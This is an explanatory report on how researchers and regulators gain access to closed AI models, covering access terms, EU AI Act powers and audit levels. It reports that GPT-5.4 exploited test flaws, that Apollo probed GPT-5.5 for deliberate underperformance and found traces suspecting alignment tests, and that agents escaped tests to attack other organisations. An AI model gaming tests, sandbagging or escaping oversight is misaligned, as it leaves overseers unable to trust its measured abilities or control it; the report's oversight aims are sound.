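In 2023, Bucknall and Trager studied 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access safety research requires. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and in 26 of those they studied models that they or their employers had built. Academics wrote 18, of which ten used open-weight models, five used an API and one used a model its authors had built. The sample probably overstates the companies' share of the field, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those.

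Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that whether they took on a project often depended on access. Eight complained that providers revealed too little about their models. In one published case, an author's explanation of a model's behaviour depended on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback, which the author later learned was wrong.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that offers more information about each model, output scores, control over sampling, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Providers have since restricted several of these features, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning endpoint. Their survey predates commercial reasoning models, so the recommendations don't include reasoning traces.

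### Terms to put in writing

A researcher negotiating access today should settle nine things:

| Term | What to ask for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An exact identifier, and a shutdown date that leaves time to repeat the study | Later answers come from a different model |
| Safety classifiers | On, off or both, with a record of what they blocked | A blocked request looks like a refusal by the model |
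| Refusal training | A "helpful-only" version, which also answers harmful requests | Refusals make the model look less capable than it is |
| Reasoning | Raw traces, and the option to turn reasoning off | The researcher sees what the model answered but not why |
| Log-probabilities | Scores for text the researcher supplies | A rare answer can take tens of thousands of requests to find |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train private copies | Suppressed abilities stay hidden |
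| Query limits | Enough for the whole study and one full repeat | The sample is too small to show rare failures |
| Account protection | A named contact, and a promise not to suspend the account for agreed tests | An automatic ban ends the study |
| Publication | A deadline for the provider's comments, and no veto over conclusions | The public may see only the findings the provider likes |

Few studies need all nine. A team checking whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice should leave the classifiers on, because patients will use the chatbot with them on, and doesn't need to fine-tune it. A team measuring whether the model could help someone make a virus needs the classifiers turned off and a version of the model without refusal training.

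### What providers offer in 2026

Providers offer researchers three main kinds of access, none of which covers the whole list:

| Programme | What it adds to an ordinary account | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| API credits | Cheaper queries | Any extra view of the model |
| Trusted access | Fewer blocked requests in fields such as cybersecurity | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, raw reasoning |
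| Pre-release testing | Early versions, sometimes with safeguards off and traces visible | Time, access to internals, full control over publication |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's credits for safety research and academic programmes from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It counts credits as giving an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them, unlike a grant from a charity. It also notes that text in languages with little training data costs more to process, so the same credits pay for fewer tests in those languages.

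Trusted-access programmes are designed for people who want to use a model's abilities, so they are less helpful to researchers who want to measure those abilities. For example, vetted users of Claude Mythos 5.2 still can't set the temperature or turn reasoning off.

Outside researchers get the most access through pre-release testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors by default get models that are public or ready for release. If a test requires more, OpenAI may provide helpful-only models or non-public information. For GPT-5, it gave several organisations the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or credits, and says the payment never depends on the results.

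### Versions and deadlines

The version of a model that outsiders test before a release may differ from the one that customers later use, because a developer can keep training a model after sharing a checkpoint (a version saved during training). A test of the checkpoint alone could miss a new ability or report a fault that the developer has since fixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

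Assessors often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. By comparison, the longest assessments in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy last more than 20 business days.

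Longer testing periods are possible. According to a Google report quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024 and could turn its safety filters down or off. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Because this was a test of a monitoring system, OpenAI presumably didn't have to delay a launch for it.

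A week of access can be too short even for a simple test. At three requests a minute, a team would need the whole week to collect the 30,000 answers required to find a one-in-10,000 behaviour. If it then found a mistake in its prompt, it would have no time to start again.

Checking the results also takes time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours, so a team with no time to read the transcripts would have published a figure more than twice as high.

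### Budgets and reasoning traces

The number of queries a researcher can run may affect the result itself as well as its precision. When the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on simulated hacking tasks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test did not reach the limit of the agents' ability. A researcher with a small grant should report the result as what the model achieved for the money spent, not as the most it can do.

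Traces can show researchers when to be cautious about a reassuring result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its traces showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. Without the traces, Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

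### How GPT-6 Astra's interface changed a study

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had to redesign part of an experiment because they couldn't turn a model's reasoning off. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, in eleven closed models. Their main test worked as follows:

1. The model reads one of 240 short stories and decides whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable.
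2. The researchers send back the same conversation with an added objection, such as "I don't think your answer is right", and ask for a final answer.
3. They repeat this without the objection, as a control.

The effect of the objection is

Δ = share of answers changed with the objection - share changed without it.

For the comparison to be fair, everything before the objection has to stay the same. Huang and Zhang turned reasoning off or down to a minimum for nine models, so they only had to send back the visible answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning was hidden, typically about 190 tokens per reply, and they couldn't send it back. GPT-6 Astra also always reasoned, but OpenAI's API returned the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the researchers could send back without being able to read it. They included the original block in 29,402 of Astra's 31,936 replays. The rest used answers for which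 the model had produced no block.

In the main set of 24,000 replays, Astra changed its answer only twice. When a user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite view, GPT-5 Mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control. Astra may be harder to sway, but it also had access to its earlier reasoning, and GPT-5 Mini did not.

To test whether the reasoning made the difference, the team removed the blocks from the six stories on which Astra was least certain. Astra then changed 8 of 360 answers under pressure, compared with none when the blocks were attached. All eight changes came from three stories, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.25 in a test that compared the stories). Astra could also still reason afresh before its new answer, even without the old reasoning.

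The study can therefore show that Astra rarely gave in under these conditions, but not how much its reasoning contributed. A setting that turned reasoning off would have let the team test Astra the same way as most of the other models. Later defences also make some variations harder. For example, GPT-6.2 discards reasoning that follows an edited message, so a researcher who rewords the story can't keep the original reasoning with it.

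### Permission to publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show why researchers should read publication terms closely. One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models, including individual checkpoints, as confidential. If an assessor finds a fault in a checkpoint and OpenAI releases a later version, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI approves its publication.

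Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on a publicly available version without treating the results as confidential. It also lifts most other restrictions after two years, except those on trade secrets. Researchers should ask for this wording, along with a list of permitted reasons for cuts and the right to publish if the provider hasn't replied by a deadline of, say, 30 days.

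OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it points to published work by METR, Apollo and Irregular, a security testing company. The published work shows that assessors can publish, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has stopped anyone else from doing so.

Researchers can make access easier to arrange by showing how they will protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the staff directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

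### Account bans and safe harbour

Terms of service usually forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards, which many safety researchers need to try. An automated system may not be able to distinguish these researchers from attackers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers and found that the developers could suspend researchers' accounts when enforcing their terms, and that few had an adequate appeals process. In the United States, researchers might also face claims under computer-misuse or copyright law.

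In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers, with legal and technical parts. Under the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical part, it would not suspend their accounts for such work, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still stop a study by suspending the researcher's account.

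Attackers might claim to be researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour, but a company could still stop anyone who uses a model to cause harm or hides what they found. It could also ask researchers to register risky tests in advance. A safe harbour waives only the company's own right to sue, so it can't protect researchers from prosecutors or other companies. The company would also still decide which features of the model anyone can use.

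In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Until one does, researchers should get written permission for their tests and use a separate account, so that a ban doesn't also cut off their colleagues.

### The AEF-1 standard

Researchers can take some of their terms from AEF-1, a standard published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least to be able to ask a model open-ended questions, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to revise and repeat their tests, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

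SecureBio says its own principles expand on AEF-1 and that it follows them in every model assessment, so readers can hold it to them. AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access" for the characteristics under test, but a provider and an evaluator may disagree about what is sufficient. Researchers should therefore attach a list of the exact features and dates they need.

OpenAI's playbook complements AEF-1 by recommending what a report should disclose, including the claim being tested, the exact model and safeguards, the tools and budget, and how many answers were spoiled by refusals. A researcher can publish these details only if the access agreement allows it, so the two sides should settle what can be published at the start too.

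### Experiments on a model's internals from a distance

A researcher can study a model's internals without having a copy of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service run from Northeastern University in the United States, makes this possible for large open-weight models:

1. On their own computer, the researcher writes code that marks which activations to read or change.
2. The code goes to the service, where the weights stay.
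3. The service runs the model and carries out the researcher's instructions as the computation reaches each marked point.
4. The service returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model keeps track of whom to email. Prompt A tells it to write to Ana, and prompt B, otherwise identical, tells it to write to Ben. The researcher measures the model's preference as D = log p(Ana) - log p(Ben) and gets 4 for prompt A and -4 for prompt B. Next, the researcher runs prompt B again but replaces the activations for the name at one layer with those saved from prompt A. If D rises to 2, the replacement has moved the answer

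(2 - (-4)) / (4 - (-4)) = 0.75,

or three-quarters of the way from Ben to Ana. Doing this at every layer shows where the name has the most influence.

In a model with 80 layers, the experiment produces 80 such scores. The activations for a 1,000-token prompt, with 8,192 values per layer for each token, would come to about 655 million numbers. A provider of a closed model could return the scores and withhold the activations. Bucknall and Trager likewise point out that researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, without seeing the activations.

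Small results can still reveal secrets. A competitor who sees 80 scores, one per layer, can infer that the model has 80 layers, and a malicious program could hide pieces of the weights in its output. Limiting daily output makes stealing the whole model impractical. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than 2,700 years to copy at one megabyte a day. But a description of the model's design might fit into a single day's allowance, so the provider would also have to restrict which calculations researchers can run.

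*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system for giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Evaluators would use a standard interface that provides measurements of the model's internals but not its raw parameters, and a separate control would limit what information leaves the system. The proposal also relies on secure hardware to prevent the provider from reading the evaluators' questions and code.

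### Secure enclaves

The secure hardware that can show which model is running can also keep the provider's weights from the researcher and the researcher's questions from the provider. Both sides use its protected part, a secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read:

1. Both sides agree on the software that will run and what results it may release.
2. The hardware measures the software and signs the measurement.
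3. Each side checks the signature, then sends its encrypted material and the key to the enclave.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

In August 2026, the evaluation organisation AVERI reported using hardware attestation (the signed measurement in step 2) to test Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. In an ordinary API test, Google would have received the prompts in plain text. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI still had to rely on Google to some extent, because Google remained part of the chain of trust.

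The Gemini pilot shows that an outsider can keep test questions secret from the provider of a closed frontier model. As of November 2026, nobody had published a pilot in which an outsider examined or changed such a model's activations. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves need to become more efficient for large computations and still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

### When providers choose their critics

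Vetting lets providers avoid awkward research. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' control over access programmes let them favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. The industry's position, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), is that developers may bring in assessors when they judge it useful and involve them as deeply as they see fit.

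Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill for access may avoid publishing findings that could lead the company to withdraw it, even if the company has never rejected anyone. In its 2026 risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stood by its conclusions, but a buyer or regulator might have wanted those comparisons.

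Providers need to keep thieves and attackers away from sensitive models. That justifies checking a researcher's identity and security, but not judging whether the research question is welcome. The provider could do the security check and give written reasons for any rejection, and an independent panel could choose among the projects that passed. If 60 qualified teams applied for 20 places, the panel could draw lots among the proposals it considered equally good. Harrington and Vermeulen also recommend an independently mediated programme, though they expect it would probably require government action.

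Funding should be independent too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. But the Forum represents the companies, so it shouldn't decide who receives the money.

Even researchers who choose their own questions may depend on others to run the tests. In a 2025 exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run any of the models. They also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that those that controlled a test's design, but not the computing and model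 access needed to run it, were at most partly independent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fair programme should give researchers the means to run and repeat their own tests.

A provider could give every customer stable model versions, published sampling settings and a safe harbour, and vet researchers only for access to helpful-only models and model internals. Critics the provider would never invite could then at least test the product the public uses.

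## Giving a regulator access it can use

A regulator has to supervise every provider the law covers, including those that would rather keep it out, whereas a researcher turned away by one provider can study another company's model. The regulator may also have to defend its findings in court, so it needs evidence beyond what the provider chose to show it.

### Four tests of oversight power

Oversight power is what an overseer can find out, verify or require without relying on the provider's word alone. Four questions help to measure it:

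1. Can the regulator get the access without the provider's consent?
2. Can it verify what the provider shows it?
3. Can it repeat the test later on the same version of the model?
4. Can it act on the result?

Suppose a provider says its model refuses to help people attack hospital computers, and a regulator doubts it. The regulator could look for evidence in five ways:

| Access | Without consent? | Verify? | Repeat? | Act? |
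|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API account | Yes, until the provider closes the account | The answers, but not which model or filters produced them | Until the provider changes or retires the version | Only under a separate legal power |
| Pre-release test by agreement | No | The answers, but not that the public will get the same version | Only if the agreement says so | It can advise a delay but not order one |
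| Demand for logs | Yes, with a legal power | Only against a second record | It can reread the logs but not rerun the model | Yes, if the law also lets it order changes |
| On-site inspection | Yes, with a legal power | Whatever inspectors can examine during the visit | Only if the provider has to keep the version | Yes, if the law also lets it order changes |
| Staff placed inside the company | Only if a law requires it | Documents against daily practice | While the version exists and the staff can use it | They can warn early, but somebody needs the power to respond |

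The public account shows the regulator the least, but it is the only one of the five that needs neither an agreement nor a special law. The provider also can't prepare special answers if it doesn't know who is asking. A pre-release test can show much more, but the provider chooses the version and can decline the next test. The regulator can combine the two by testing the early version, asking the same questions through a public account after launch, and asking the provider to explain any differences.

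Logs are harder to check because the provider writes them. If the provider sends the regulator a hash of its list of sessions every night, it can't change the list later without the regulator noticing. The regulator can then pick sessions from the list at random and ask for their records. If the provider has deleted 2% of the records, 150 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing record. This won't find a session that the provider never listed, so the regulator should also compare the list with customers' bills.

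Inspectors can open files that nobody prepared for them, but a short visit may miss how the company normally works. Regulator staff placed inside the company could see, for example, whether managers postpone a launch after a bad test result.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the broadest powers now in force. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models.

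The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The article also makes the provider responsible for incomplete or misleading answers from its lawyers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model directly, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can test to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

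A provider that refuses information or access, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

These powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had adopted detailed rules on 20 July, which entered into force on 10 August. They say much more about access than the Act does. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include:

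- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't always demand everything. It must specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't technically comply with an interface too slow to use. The rules allow what outside evaluators call full white-box access.

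The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, if confidentiality requires it, so that the provider doesn't see the test questions.

#### How the EU's powers do on the four tests

The European Commission can evaluate a model without the provider's consent, but it still needs the provider's cooperation. It can fine a company that refuses, but Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act don't let it seize the model's weights. They also don't mention searching offices or placing staff in them, though an evaluation with employee-level access could come close to an inspection in practice.

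Access to the hosting infrastructure lets the Commission check whether the copy it tests is the one customers use. It could then also check the public service, using the methods for comparing two sets of answers.

The Commission may be unable to repeat a test, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly requires a provider to keep old versions of a model. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or later if an investigation restarts the limitation period, but providers retire many models much sooner. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, so METR couldn't test it. The Commission could try to make preservation a condition of an access request, but the model may already be gone by then.

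A general duty to keep retired versions would solve this at little cost. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The provider would also have to keep the system prompt, the classifiers and the software needed to run the model.

The EU does best on the fourth test. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, with only initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

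### How the EU has used its powers so far

On 24 August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of the most advanced models received extra questions about risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked what access they give outside evaluators. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

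In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. It later asked for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

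By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information in these cases, so it had not yet used its power to test the models.

When a regulator asks a company how many incidents there were, the company counts its own failures. The threat of a fine is a reason to count honestly, but the European Commission needs another source to discover a false answer. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee could tell the Commission which logs to request.

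The Commission may also have trouble applying the Act to these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers such escapes, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested its reach. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption does apply, the EU's powers would be weakest over the models that companies test without their usual safeguards.

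### The Code of Practice

Most makers of the most advanced models have agreed to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models that could cause harm on a large scale.

The chapter calls for tests by independent outside evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second could become a common excuse because few organisations can run these tests.

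Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which a company and an evaluator could interpret very differently. The yardstick for time is clearer, at 20 business days, at least four times as long as the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

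The Code helps a regulator only indirectly, because the provider chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms. But the AI Office can compare the outside evaluator's report with the provider's own account. The Commission could use the answers to its August questions to publish a list of what "appropriate" access includes at a minimum, starting with the raw reasoning trace and a version of the model without refusal training.

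### American and British access

In the United States, the federal government tests AI models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute works similarly. Neither body can use these agreements to make an unwilling company hand over a model.

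California and New York can compel companies to report, but their laws don't give regulators a right to test a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

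| Body | What it may see | What it may compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission | Documents, source code, weights and anything employees can use, if the evaluation needs it | Access, changes to a model or its withdrawal, with fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| US federal centre | What companies agree to show | Nothing under the agreements |
| California | Published reports, summaries of internal risk, and serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
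| New York | Published safety plans, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The reports, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| UK AI Security Institute | What companies agree to show | Nothing |

Companies may share an unfinished model sooner, while there is still time to fix faults, if testing is voluntary and the testing body can't fine them. But they can also end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

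Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by then. The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

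Schiff's bill would help most with the fourth test, because a company would have to satisfy the regulator before it could launch. The SAFE AI Act would help more with verification, because evaluators could see models that the company uses internally and never releases. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

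### Four levels of assurance

A regulator also has to decide how much confidence it needs in a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits by private organisations. An assurance level describes how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator receives.

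| Level | Time | Access it needs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with reasoning traces and token scores; classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Hidden systems, and practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; skilled fraud |
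| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. It would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. At the third level, an auditor could conclude that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, based on a comparison of the computing power the company owns with what each known project used.

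The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose main product is well controlled but whose internal models have fewer safeguards and more permissions. Another company might protect its public API well but store its model weights insecurely, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the API's safeguards.

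They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier companies and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

In January 2026, the team thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon. That now looks optimistic, because AAL-3 requires white-box access to every model, and by November nobody had published a pilot of such access to any closed frontier model.

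A private auditor can't fine a company that refuses access. Under the proposal, the auditor should instead assume the worst about anything the company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. This works if customers, insurers or investors insist on a clean report. Otherwise the company can dismiss the auditor, so a regulator with legal powers would still have to require the audit.

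### Secrets, security, staff and capture

Companies worry that a regulator with employee-level access would learn how the companies train their models, and that a leak would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" can read a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where those secrets would be useful.

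EU procedure creates a less obvious route for leaks. A company facing a fine can ask to see the Commission's file, which may include another company's documents. Under the implementing regulation, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally see the unredacted file. If one of them goes to work for the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, the Commission must be told. That should deter casual leaks, but experts may still remember what they read when they change jobs.

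Thieves could also target the regulator's own systems. If an agency stored the weights of five leading models, thieves could steal them all from one place. The agency can avoid this by testing each model on the provider's machines. Secure enclaves may eventually protect both the regulator and the provider. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, built by the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

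The Commission has the power to switch off a provider's logging. If it did so and someone stole an official's login, the provider might have no record of what the thief did. To reduce this risk, the Commission could keep its own record where its staff can't alter it. It could also let the provider see how much data leaves the system, but not the test questions.

Finding enough skilled people is the hardest problem. Agence Europe reported before the powers began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. These staff can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission can appoint others. But when judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months, and the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models often have such contracts.

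The rule doesn't ban them, and the Commission could use them to design a test while its own staff run it and write the conclusions. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. Hiring people who can tell when an answer is wrong would help more than another round of questions.

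Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. An evaluator who spends two years in a company's office may come to share its view of which risks matter, or hope for a job there. Short postings, work in pairs and a waiting period before evaluators can join the company would reduce this risk. The evaluators should also report to a team that has no daily contact with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

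A government could also misuse its access, for example to punish a company whose model criticises the government. Article 92 offers some protection by requiring each request for access to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, which the company can then challenge in court. A law that places evaluators inside companies would need a similar limit, because evaluators who are always on site can open files without giving a reason for each one.
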